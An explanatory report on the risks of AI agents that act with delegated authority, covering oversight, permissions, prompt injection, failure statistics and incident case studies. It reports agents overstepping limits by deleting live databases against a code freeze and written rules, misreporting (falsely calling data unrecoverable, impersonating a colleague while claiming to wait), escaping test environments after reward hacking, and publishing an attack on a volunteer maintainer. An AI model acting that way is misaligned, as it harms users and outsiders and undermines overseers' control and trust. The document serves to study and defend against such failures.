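# Risks of AI agents that act with delegated authority, and the tabletop exercises used to study them

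## AI agents and the authority people delegate to them

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, which let it act in other computer systems as well as produce text. People and organisations give agents permission to edit databases, make payments, change software and fill in forms on websites. In some ordinary deployments and some tests, agents have caused harm or reached systems that nobody had authorised them to use. Governments and companies have begun to rehearse such incidents in tabletop exercises, guided discussions in which people in assigned roles respond to an invented incident. The organisers release new information in stages and afterwards record what the players decided, lacked and asked for.

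There is no generally accepted definition of an AI agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, counts any AI system with tools that let it take actions. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 products, is more restrictive. It required an agent to make at least three tool calls on its own, have write access to a computer and work towards a general goal without step-by-step instructions. *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of four British regulators, also includes systems that run on algorithms other than language models, but it excludes assistants that only look up information because they do not take actions.

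### How an agent carries out a task

A tool is any function outside the model that the agent can call, such as a database query, a web browser or a payment service. Suppose a customer tells a company's help desk that her invoices still go to an old address. The software around the model gives it the text of the ticket, the company's instructions and a list of available tools. The model produces a structured request to look up the customer's record. The software runs the request and returns the record to the model as text. The model then produces a second request, to update the address. Once the database confirms the change, the model writes a reply to the customer and closes the ticket.

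Nothing outside the model changed until the second request. A chatbot could have drafted the same reply, but a clerk would then have had to open the record and type in the address, and might have noticed a mistake. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) treats the tool call as the moment that matters for security, because that is when a plan in text becomes an effect on another system. The paper counts the lookup as well as the edit, since reading a record can expose private data. Words such as "choose" and "decide" are shorthand for computation here, as Staufer and colleagues say of their own usage.

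### Credentials, permissions and delegated autonomy

A customer database checks credentials and permissions before it accepts an edit. A credential is a password, key or digital token that shows a system which account a request comes from. A permission is a rule about what that account may do. Surapani and colleagues stress that an agent can hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a particular request.

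In the help-desk example, the company could give the agent an account that can only read tickets and edit the address of the customer whose ticket is open. Security engineers call this least privilege. Giving the agent an account with access to every field of every record would take less work, but the database would then accept an edit to the wrong customer's record just as it accepts a correct one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, calls for limiting an agent's permissions to the minimum for its current task and changing them as the task changes. Limiting permissions becomes harder when an agent passes part of its work to other agents, because each handover can also pass on authority that the original user never meant to give.

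Delegated autonomy is the range of actions an agent may take for someone without asking first. It is narrower than permission, because the help-desk agent may have an account that can issue refunds but be instructed to ask a clerk before each one. It also differs from capability, as *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) argues. A model's skill at handling refunds does not determine how freely a company should let it issue them.

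### Degrees of oversight

At the strictest setting, a person approves every action. The help-desk agent must wait for approval before the lookup and again before changing the address. Under a looser arrangement, the agent runs alone until it reaches a step that the deployer has marked as risky, which a person must approve. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software around language models, lists sensitive data, irreversible operations and low confidence as typical triggers for approval. The company might let the agent correct addresses on its own but require a clerk to approve refunds. An even looser arrangement has a person review the work afterwards. A clerk might read through the day's changes each evening, but she can repair only the mistakes that can still be undone.

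Requiring a person to approve every action protects less than it appears to. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approved 97% of the permission prompts they saw. The same users rejected 39% of the plans it proposed, so they did not approve everything out of habit. Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which the organisers replaced the text of one prompt partway through each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic had an interest in the result because it sells the product, and the testers had less to lose than a programmer at work because the code was not their own. These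 limitations do less to explain why refusals fell over a session.

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in late October it began extending the change to most of its Claude apps. The check allows actions it classes as safe and blocks the rest. In Claude Code, manual approval returns after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. That same month, Australia's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), advised individuals to keep agents to low-risk tasks and to have a person review, approve and monitor what they do (ASD, 2026). Anthropic also still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, but the two differ over routine steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* is closer to Anthropic's position on those steps.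 It states that people cannot approve each action in a long chain, and proposes placing human decisions according to an action's risk and reversibility, with more autonomy for agents that have proved reliable.

Users had moved in this direction before the default changed. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rose above 40% by their 750th session. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of the agent's work between a person's messages), compared with 5% for new users. The company interprets this as a shift from approving actions to watching the agent work. That is plausible, but the interruption rate doesn't measure whether people stepped in when it mattered.

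### Who can see and stop an agent

The developer is the company that trains the model. The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to work and gives it permissions (in the example, the company with the help desk). The user sets the task. An affected outsider has no part in the arrangement but owns data or a system that the agent accesses, such as a website it visits. One company can fill two of these roles, and often a software vendor supplies the deployer with a ready-made agent that runs on the developer's model.

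A developer can see and control only part of what agents built on its models do. Anthropic can follow a session from start to finish in its own product. When other companies build agents on its models, it sees individual tool calls but cannot reliably link them into a session or tell whether a person checks the result later. It can change the model or refuse service, but it cannot withdraw a database permission that a deployer granted. The deployer can withdraw that permission at once and controls the logs of its own systems, but it cannot inspect the model's underlying behaviour.

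Even the people closest to an agent cannot always stop it easily. Of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues examined, 20 had a documented way to pause or stop the agent, and four that act autonomously had none documented. Some business platforms only let users stop all agents at once. Ten products showed users a detailed trace of the agent's actions, and in five the user could not easily step in once the task had begun. Outsiders are in the weakest position, because when they notice odd activity they may first have to work out that an agent caused it, and then whose agent it was. For 21 of the products, the survey found no documented practice of telling people they were dealing with an AI, and only seven had published stable technical identifiers that a website's owner could check. The survey relied on public documents up to the end of 2025, so some products may have had controls that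 their makers never described.

### Incidents, near misses and loss of control

In *Name it to tame it*, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is an AI hazard. For agents with delegated authority, the definition of an incident should also cover any event in which an agent accesses systems it had no authority over. It is an incident if the help-desk agent overwrites the wrong customer's address and a stranger receives her invoices, or if the agent opens the payroll database, even if it changes nothing. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as when the agent proposes the wrong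 edit and a clerk refuses it.

Developers and deployers often run agents in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions away from real systems. If an agent makes a mistake in a sandboxed copy of a customer database, the real database is unaffected. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that sandboxes take work to maintain because someone has to configure each new capability. A sandboxed agent also cannot do tasks that require access to real systems, such as correcting a customer's address. Staufer and colleagues found documented sandboxes or similar isolation for nine of the 30 products they studied.

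Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts outside anyone's control and regaining control is hard or impossible. Most incidents fall far short of this, because somebody can still cancel the credential, restore the data and switch the agent off. The Singapore AI Safety Institute report describes AI behaviour that undermines human control as both a present problem for safety testing and an early warning of loss of control.

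### Agents in late 2026

Agents can now complete long pieces of technical work. The research organisation METR timed skilled professionals on most of a set of more than a hundred tasks, largely in software, machine learning and cyber security. For each agent, it fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. METR added Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, with an estimated horizon of nearly five hours. By 8 May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a notice that results above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, so the measure can no longer rank agents above that length. Task length is based on how long a person would take, and agents usually finish several times faster. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, and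 METR found that agents do worse on messier ones.

Programmers have taken up agents faster than anyone else. In a February 2026 study, Anthropic sampled almost a million tool calls from its customers' traffic and found that nearly half were for software engineering. No other field had more than a few per cent. In a later analysis of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic reported that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with signs of coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025, and that Claude Code users spent an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Other industries have started using agents too. According to DRCF, the insurer Allianz uses seven agents together to process claims for spoiled food.

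How much people let agents do unsupervised has changed within the year. In March 2026, DRCF said most deployments were either assistants that propose steps or operators that handle one bounded workflow, and called more independent agents mostly theoretical. By August, the self-driving vehicle company Nuro had research agents working overnight and leaving finished code for people to review in the morning, one of several such cases Anthropic described. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with all permission prompts switched off.

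Most agent actions are still minor. Anthropic estimated in February that 80% of tool calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, 73% had a person involved in some way, and 0.8% were irreversible. These estimates are rough because Claude classified the calls with only a partial view of each customer's system. Even a small percentage can be a large number of actions when the total is very large.

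### Kinds of evidence

Theory can explain why an agent with certain permissions might go wrong, but not how often it will. Case reports establish that an incident happened, what authority the agent had and how people responded, but they depend on what companies choose to publish. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that public incident databases usually leave out sensitive material that investigators may need to find the cause, such as the reasoning text an agent produced before it acted. Experiments can measure how often a failure occurs under known conditions, though those conditions may not closely resemble real work. Usage records show how much autonomy people actually grant and how often they step in, as far as the developer can see. Tabletop exercises are used to study what officials or managers would do with the powers, information and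 contacts they have, and which of these they would find missing. Because the organisers invent the incident, an exercise cannot show how likely it is.

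## How a routine task can turn into an incident

An agent can cause an incident during ordinary work even when its software has no fault and nobody intends harm. Researchers have described several ways this can happen, which often combine. For example, a vague instruction does more damage when the agent has broad permissions and nobody checks the result.

### Vague goals and obstacles

Suppose an office manager asks an agent to clear the old files off a shared drive. She means last year's drafts, but the signed contracts stored beside them are even older. A new employee would probably ask which files she meant. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested what agents do when instructions are ambiguous. They used 69 routine software-maintenance tasks, such as deleting an out-of-date branch of code, and varied only the wording of the instruction. When the wording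 identified the target exactly, 68% of the runs in which an agent acted were correct and went no further than necessary. With the vaguest wording, that share fell to 9%, and in 75% of the runs the agent acted on the wrong object. The possible damage barely affected whether agents went ahead. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the instruction described a contained system and in 64.0% when it described a shared or live one.

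The researchers switched off all confirmation prompts and used simplified copies of real systems. They warn against treating their rates as a forecast of incidents. None of the three models they used was among the strongest available by late 2026.

An agent may also treat an obstacle as part of the task. If a folder on the shared drive can't be deleted, somebody may have protected it on purpose, but an agent trying to empty the drive may keep looking for a way to delete it. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave agents programming repairs that they could not finish without outside help, for instance because the files were read-only. In 98.6% of these runs the agent had enough evidence to recognise that it needed help, on average after seven or eight steps. It then made 39 more tool calls on average, and about a third of the runs continued to the limit of 80 steps.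 In about 4% of runs the agent requested something unsafe, such as access to protected credentials, always after it had this evidence.

Adding a tool for handing the problem to a person, with instructions on when to use it, cut the share of runs that reached the limit from 34% to 6.7% and the share with unsafe requests from 3.9% to 0.7%. The agents could already end a task and report it as unverified, so the improvement seems to come from making a request for help an explicit option. One small drawback was that in ten runs the agent handed over a problem that would have cleared on a retry. Chen and colleagues attribute the agents' persistence to training that rewards finished tasks. This explanation is reasonable, but their experiment cannot confirm it because they did not vary the training.

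### Permissions wider than the task

An assistant that books meetings through a manager's account needs only her calendar, but it can also read her email and open every personnel file she can.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in a simulated software company where an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the next 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The task did not require editing user accounts, but the login allowed it. Agents can also grant excessive permissions. Anthropic reports that Claude, asked to set up read-only access to billing data, chose a role with full administrative control. The company's automated check caught the mismatch,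 so this was a near miss.

Narrower permissions limit the damage an agent can do but do not keep it to its task. Software practitioners who took part in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed inside the allowed workspace but did more than they were asked to do.

Authority can also spread between agents. Suppose a booking agent that isn't authorized to issue refunds asks the finance agent to issue one. If the finance agent assumes that any request from another agent is legitimate, the booking agent can in effect issue refunds. Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report by Australia's Gradient Institute for the Australian government, recommends narrowing authority at each handover and checking it again at each sensitive action.

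### Prompt injection

Prompt injection means placing text where an agent will read it, so that the agent treats it as an instruction. For example, a company might receive an invoice with an added instruction for automated readers to change the supplier's bank details. A clerk would find this suspicious, but an accounts agent may follow it because the agent receives both the invoice and its employer's instructions as text. The attack works only if the agent reads outside material and has the authority to take a harmful action, so a company can reduce the risk by restricting either.

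Developers also screen incoming text and compare an agent's actions with the user's request. In a test Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against recent Claude models with Anthropic's automated check on. The success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a similar check was 5.8%. The testers left out the safeguards that both companies build into their browser products. They had also tuned the attacks on an older Claude model, and attacks tuned on a current model might succeed more often.

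### Actions that cannot be undone

If an agent emails a price list to the wrong customers, restoring the agent to an earlier saved state does not recall the email. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs and judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35. In 56 runs, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. Restoring can also add to the harm, because an agent with no record of a payment it has already made may pay again.

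Small steps can also add up to something irreversible. An agent asked to cut the cost of a conference might cancel some hotel rooms, then a coach, then the caterer. Each cancellation is within its authority, but together they make the conference impossible to hold. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026), a conceptual paper on military agents, proposes a budget for such steps. Each action gets a score from 0 (fully reversible) to 1, and the agent must pause for a person's approval when the running total reaches a set limit. If the limit were 1 and each cancellation scored 0.3, the agent would reach the limit at the fourth cancellation. The method depends on somebody scoring the actions sensibly, and Sahoo demonstrates it only on an invented mission.

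### Habitual approval and outdated information

A shopkeeper who has approved thirty sensible stock orders in a morning may approve the thirty-first without noticing an extra zero. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, refusals of a dangerous command fell as the session went on, which fits this pattern. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review had contributed to 105 of 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of the 105, the user had let actions through without any prompt. In 31, some of them also among the 80, a prompt showed the command but not what it would do to the files.

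According to *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), the information needed to judge an action may lie outside it, so reading a request more carefully would not always help. A request to upload a report looks harmless unless the reviewer knows that an earlier step copied customers' addresses into it. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* also described skipping reviews when short of time, so a long record of approvals is weak evidence that people trust an agent.

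People who do pay attention may still act on outdated information. A supervisor who last checked at nine might tell an agent at noon to continue with the second batch of orders, unaware that the agent finished that batch an hour ago and has since renumbered the rest. Her instruction would have made sense at nine, but it now refers to the wrong orders. Sahoo suggests that agents send summaries at fixed intervals and lose the power to take irreversible actions whenever a person fails to confirm a summary.

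### Agents with different owners

Suppose a retailer's purchasing agent orders extra stock whenever delivery times lengthen, while a supplier's sales agent quotes longer delivery times whenever orders rise. Orders then keep growing, even though each agent is following its owner's instructions. The retailer can switch off its own agent, but it cannot inspect the supplier's agent or cancel what that agent has already arranged with others.

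Reid and colleagues sort deployments by the rules that the interacting agents share. An organisation that runs every agent can stop them all. Where several organisations work under a shared agreement, each can stop only its own agents, and stopping the others depends on the agreement. On the open internet, there may be no common rules and no way to identify the other agent's owner. A company can enter this last situation without noticing, for example when a customer starts using her own agent to contact the help desk and the company's agent has to deal with one that the company does not govern.

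Agents can also reinforce each other's mistakes. Reid and colleagues recount an episode from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents built on several companies' models share a digital workspace. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When it asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them that there was no list. Mixing models did not prevent this, and may help less in general than it seems. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

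A person eventually ended the search because one organisation ran the workspace. When a workspace has several owners, it may be unclear who should step in. It may also be impossible to blame any one agent if the harm came from many steps that were each reasonable.

### Small error rates over many actions

Even a very reliable agent becomes likely to make a serious error if it takes enough actions. If each action has a probability *p* of a serious error, and errors are independent of one another, the chance of at least one error in *N* actions is

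1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If an agent has an independent 0.1% chance of failing on each action, the chance of at least one failure is about 9.5% over 100 actions and about 63% over 1,000 (1 − 0.999^1000). Making the agent ten times more reliable lowers the chance over 1,000 actions to about 9.5%, but it returns to about 63% if the agent's owner then gives it ten times as much to do.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord applied similar reasoning to tests of AI agents. He suggested that an agent's chance of failing might be the same for each minute the task would take a person. The agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, would then be its half-life, and it would succeed a quarter of the time on tasks twice as long. Ord offered this model as a baseline, and according to *Within-task hazards of AI agents*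 (2026), he has since concluded that the failure rate probably declines as a task goes on.

The same paper points out that the data can show such a decline even if no task becomes safer. If half of an agent's tasks are hard, with a 1% chance of failure at each action, and half are easy, with a 0.01% chance, the average failure rate starts at about 0.5% per action. After 100 actions, nearly two-thirds of the hard tasks have failed, so most of the surviving tasks are easy and the average has fallen to about 0.28%.

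Independence is also a poor assumption because one error often leads to others. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the original error typically occurred about 18% of the way through, and the visible failure came much later. In 72% of the runs, information that contradicted the error appeared in the record before the failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. The researchers used Claude to annotate the runs. They studied only failures, so the percentages do not show how often agents recover from a mistake.

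Suppose one run in ten starts with a misunderstanding that makes 1% of its actions go seriously wrong, while the other nine runs contain no errors. The average error rate is still 0.1% per action, but only about 10% of 1,000-action runs now contain an error, compared with 63% if errors were independent. Each affected run contains about ten errors. Copies of the same agent can also share a flaw, as Reid and colleagues note, so a company that runs a hundred copies may see many fail in the same way at once.

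### Time to notice and time to stop

How much an error costs depends on how long it continues. A rough estimate is

loss = harm per hour × (hours to notice + hours to stop)

Suppose an agent pays out $500 an hour in mistaken refunds. The company notices after two hours and needs another six to stop it, so it loses $4,000. Halving the time to notice would save $500, while halving the time to stop would save $1,500.

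The time it takes to notice a problem depends mostly on engineering: whether the system logs each refund, compares the total with a normal day's and raises an alarm. The time it takes to stop the agent depends mostly on governance. Someone must have the authority to switch the agent off, be reachable, and know which credential to cancel. If a supplier runs the agent, the contract must specify who calls whom. The two overlap, since someone must be assigned to read the alarm and an engineer must build the stop button. Some agents start other agents to do part of the work, and Reid and colleagues warn that these can keep running after the first one stops.

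People may also hesitate. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes controllers who know they should take a system offline but do not, because the business depends on it or they have staked their reputation on it.

The formula assumes that harm builds up at a steady rate. But if an agent deletes the only copy of a database, nearly all the harm happens at once. A quick response then saves little, so preventing such actions matters more than responding to them quickly.

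### Accidents as failures of control

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which grew out of the work of the engineer Nancy Leveson, treats an accident as a failure to keep a system within safe limits, which can happen even when every part works as its designers intended. Many older methods of safety analysis are designed to find the part that broke. STPA suits agents because many of the problems described above arise in the interactions between a person, an agent and the systems the agent acts on.

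An analyst first lists the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. At the help desk in the previous section, a loss might be a stranger receiving a customer's invoices, and the hazard might be an agent changing a customer's address to one that nobody has verified. The analyst then maps who controls what and what information each controller gets back. At the help desk, a manager sets the rules, a clerk supervises the agent, the agent edits the database, and the clerk receives a log of the changes.

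The next step is to ask how each control action could be unsafe. In the case of suspending the agent's account, there are four possibilities:

- The clerk does not suspend it when she should.
- She suspends it when there is no need, and leaves urgent corrections undone.
- She suspends it too late.
- She restores it before anyone has found the cause.

Finally, the analyst looks for reasons each of these might happen. The clerk may see the log only at the end of the day, or need permission from a manager who is on leave. Her process model, the STPA term for her understanding of the system, may also be wrong about what the agent can do, perhaps because the vendor has updated the agent since her training. Barrett and colleagues expect errors of timing and duration to be especially hard to avoid with AI, because it can act much faster than the people controlling it.

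Controls also tend to weaken over time, as managers decide after a year without incidents that a check is unnecessary. Leveson argues that investigators who deal only with the event that set off an accident leave these weaknesses in place. In the help-desk case, correcting one address would still leave a log that nobody reads until evening.

Barrett and colleagues analysed only a simple arrangement, in which people directly control a system containing AI, and left out groups of interacting agents. They did not compare STPA with other methods, and they acknowledge that no hazard analysis can guarantee that its list is complete. STPA identifies ways an accident could happen but does not estimate how likely each one is.

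### A simulated chain of failures

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing gained unauthorised access to systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (Ozer, Erenay and Berber, 2026) uses a simulation based on the incident to compare sets of controls. In the simulation, an agent harms an outside organisation only if it completes five steps in order: it takes a prohibited shortcut to a better score, gets outside its assigned environment, obtains usable access to another system, keeps that access long enough to act, and escapes detection until it has had an effect. The probability of an incident is the product of the probabilities of the five steps.

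The researchers used a Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates a probability by repeating a random process many times, and ran it 100,000 times for each set of controls. Each run uses random values for the agent's capability, the pressure to score well, the difficulty of the task and the strength of four kinds of control: isolation, credentials, monitoring and authorisation. These values determine the five probabilities. For instance, a more capable agent is more likely to get outside its environment, and better monitoring makes the agent less likely to keep its access.

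| Controls | Simulated incidents | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Weak in all four areas | 2,498 | 2.498% |
| Strong isolation only | 1,868 | 1.868% |
| Strong monitoring only | 1,093 | 1.093% |
| Strong in all four areas | 301 | 0.301% |

Strong controls in all four areas cut simulated incidents by 88%. To test this result, Ozer and colleagues varied every coefficient in the model at random by up to 25% and repeated the comparison 300 times. The full set of controls did best every time, with reductions ranging from 74% to 98%.

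The full set of controls was certain to rank first, because in this model a stronger control can only lower the probability of a stage, and changing a coefficient by 25% never reverses its effect. The size of the reduction is more useful than the ranking, but it depends on numbers that the researchers chose by judgment. The decimal places in the table reflect the large number of runs and don't show that the model is correct.

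The researchers also acknowledge that real failures may be more closely linked than their equations allow, since one faulty setting could weaken isolation, credentials and monitoring together. If five stages each have a 50% chance of going wrong, all five will go wrong about 3% of the time when they are independent, but 50% of the time when a single cause controls them all. Linked failures make an incident more likely here because every stage has to fail, whereas in the earlier example of 1,000 actions they made a bad run rarer because a single error was enough.

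Ozer and colleagues state that no figure exists for how often this kind of event happens in the real world. The nearest figure they found came from an experiment designed to tempt models into tampering with their own rewards, where models completed the tampering in 45 of 32,768 trials (0.14%). They do not treat the two settings as equivalent.

Measuring how often incidents happen requires counting both the incidents and the actions or hours of work in which they could have occurred, and theory can't provide either count. Reid and colleagues report that public databases record only harms that have become public, and that fear for their reputation discourages companies from reporting more. The failures most often missing are the less dramatic ones that companies discover and handle internally.

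## Accidents in ordinary business use

Five accidents from 2025 and 2026 have unusually detailed public records. In four of them, a coding agent deleted data or files that its user wanted to keep. In the fifth, an agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who had turned down its work. All five happened in normal use. The next section covers incidents that happened during evaluations.

### The Replit database deletion

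Replit sells an online service in which an agent builds software from a plain-language description. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, spent nine days building an app with it. The agent could change the app's code and its database. SaaStr later explained that there was only one database, which held the live records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin had assumed that the version he was experimenting with had a separate one.

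Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the software, and according to SaaStr, he warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. Replit had no setting to enforce a freeze, so it existed only as text in the conversation. After some database queries came back empty, the agent deleted the live data. Lemkin seems to have found out when he returned for a new session, since he wrote on X that the deletion happened "between my last session and now". It is unclear how much time passed between the sessions.

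The agent then wrongly told him that the data could not be restored. On 19 July, a day after announcing the loss, Lemkin reported that Replit's rollback function had worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025). The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory documentation already described the function. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that he would now challenge an agent that made such a statement.

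Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. He announced separate databases for development and live use, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. Under Replit's current rules, the agent can read a copy of the live database but cannot modify it. Changes it makes to the structure of the development database still reach the live one when the user publishes the app and approves them.

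### Lost files at Cursor

Cursor is a code editor whose agent can run commands on the user's computer. On 13 August 2025, a user asked it to fix a problem in a web demo. The user's report, *Cursor AI Executes Destructive Command ('rm -rf ~') During Development Session* (fegome90-cmd, 2025), says that the agent, without asking, ran a command to delete the whole home folder instead of something inside the project. The operating system blocked some of the deletions, but the user still lost personal documents and settings and had no backup. The report does not mention how soon the user noticed or whether any files were recovered.

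Cursor's staff apologised. Auto-run lets the agent run commands without approval, and they recommended using it only in an isolated environment. Otherwise, they wrote, users could turn it off or restrict it to a list of permitted commands. The thread closed automatically before anyone established whether this user had auto-run on.

Similar reports continued in 2026. After a Windows user lost a Documents folder, Cursor staff replying in *Critical incident* (2026) called destructive commands outside the project "a known issue". A setting called External-File Protection covered the agent's editing tools but not its commands, and Windows had no equivalent of the extra sandbox on Apple computers. Staff also stressed that auto-run is off unless the user turns it on. In May 2026, another user gave the agent a one-word request, "sync", on a company's live server, where the agent had administrator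 rights. In *Production Data Loss Incident Caused by Cursor Agent Shell Command* (2026), the user estimated the loss at about 250 gigabytes. Staff asked about the auto-run setting and advised against giving the agent administrator rights on live systems.

### The DataTalks.Club deletion

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning. On the night of 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code to move another website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Claude advised him to keep the new site's infrastructure separate from the course platform's. Grigorev wrote in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* that he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He said in a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, that he had also switched off the permission prompts.

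The infrastructure ran on Terraform, a program that builds and deletes cloud systems and keeps a file listing what it has built. That file was still on Grigorev's old computer. Without it, Terraform treated the live platform as missing, and the agent began building a second copy. Grigorev stopped it and told it to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he fetched the files from the old computer. The agent unpacked them, which replaced the list of duplicates with a list of the live platform. It then proposed deleting everything on the list in one operation. Grigorev thought this sensible and let it go ahead.

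He noticed almost at once because the course website stopped loading. The deletion had removed the database, which held two and a half years of students' work, and, to his surprise, its automatic backups. Around midnight he paid for a higher level of AWS support, whose staff found a copy that he could not see from his own account. They restored the data, including one table of 1,943,200 rows, 24 hours after the deletion.

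Fortune (2026) traced the accident to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. Grigorev described that as one of several mistakes, most of them his, and wrote, "This incident was my fault." He now reviews every plan, runs destructive commands himself and keeps backups that Terraform does not control. He does not mention a response from Anthropic in either of his accounts.

### The PocketOS deletion

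PocketOS sells booking software to car-rental firms. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the company's systems. The agent tried to fix a credential mismatch by deleting a storage volume, which held the live database. Crane, the company's founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion took nine seconds.

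The agent's authority came from an access token for Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know it could also delete live data. It was stored in a file unrelated to the task. The agent's written rules prohibited destructive commands that the user had not requested. Railway's website gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API carried out the same deletion immediately.

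Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, who replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". The backups Crane could see were deleted along with the volume, and his most recent other copy was three months old. On Saturday morning people came to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day rebuilding reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

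Railway recovered all of PocketOS's data, according to Railway's Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions by programs. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted, while Abdelwahab answered that narrower ones existed but that the setup process had not made the choice obvious. The narrower tokens he lists for a customer's own use limit access to a workspace, a project or an environment. None would have allowed changes to domains while forbidding deletions, which is what Crane thought his token did. Crane blamed both Cursor and Railway, and left the question of Anthropic's responsibility for later.

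### The attack on a software maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent using the account crabby-rathbun submitted a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. It was responding to a request that the maintainers had labelled a "good first issue" (Willison, 2026). Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the contribution because the project had reserved that request for human contributors, PC Gamer reported. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written, which accused Shambaugh by name of prejudice and gatekeeping.

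Shambaugh could read the attack as soon as the link appeared, but he could not tell who ran the agent. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), a follow-up to his first post, he wrote that the account was still active and that nobody had claimed it. By then the news site Ars Technica had covered the story with a quotation he had never given. 404 Media reported that the site withdrew its article.

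The operator eventually came forward, anonymously. According to a post saved on Longterm Wiki, they had set up the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. It ran on OpenClaw, a program for running agents, in a sandbox and with its own accounts. The operator switched between models from several developers, so no single developer could see everything the agent did. The sandbox protected the operator's personal data but not Shambaugh, because the agent was free to publish whatever it wrote. The operator left the agent running for six days after the attack and did not explain why.

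### The cases compared

| Case | Authority the agent had | Safeguards in force | When someone noticed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Full access to one database, used for testing and live data | Written code freeze and repeated warnings | Apparently at the next session | Data restored by the day after Lemkin announced the loss |
| Cursor, August 2025 | Commands on the user's own computer | Some protection by the operating system; auto-run setting unknown | Not stated | Some personal files lost, with no backup |
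| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Control of live cloud infrastructure, with prompts off | Instruction to delete only duplicates; owner partly watching | Almost at once | Data restored after 24 hours |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Hosting token for the whole account | Written rules against destructive commands | Within ten minutes | Three-month-old backup at first, all data later |
| matplotlib, February 2026 | Its own accounts and a blog | Sandbox; project rule reserving the task for people | When the agent posted the link | Agent ran for six more days |

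In all four deletions the agent could reach more than its user believed, so none of the users knowingly accepted the risk. Lemkin thought he had two databases, and Crane thought his token could only change domains. Grigorev thought Terraform's list was stored online and his backups were independent of the database. The Cursor user expected the agent to stay inside the project.

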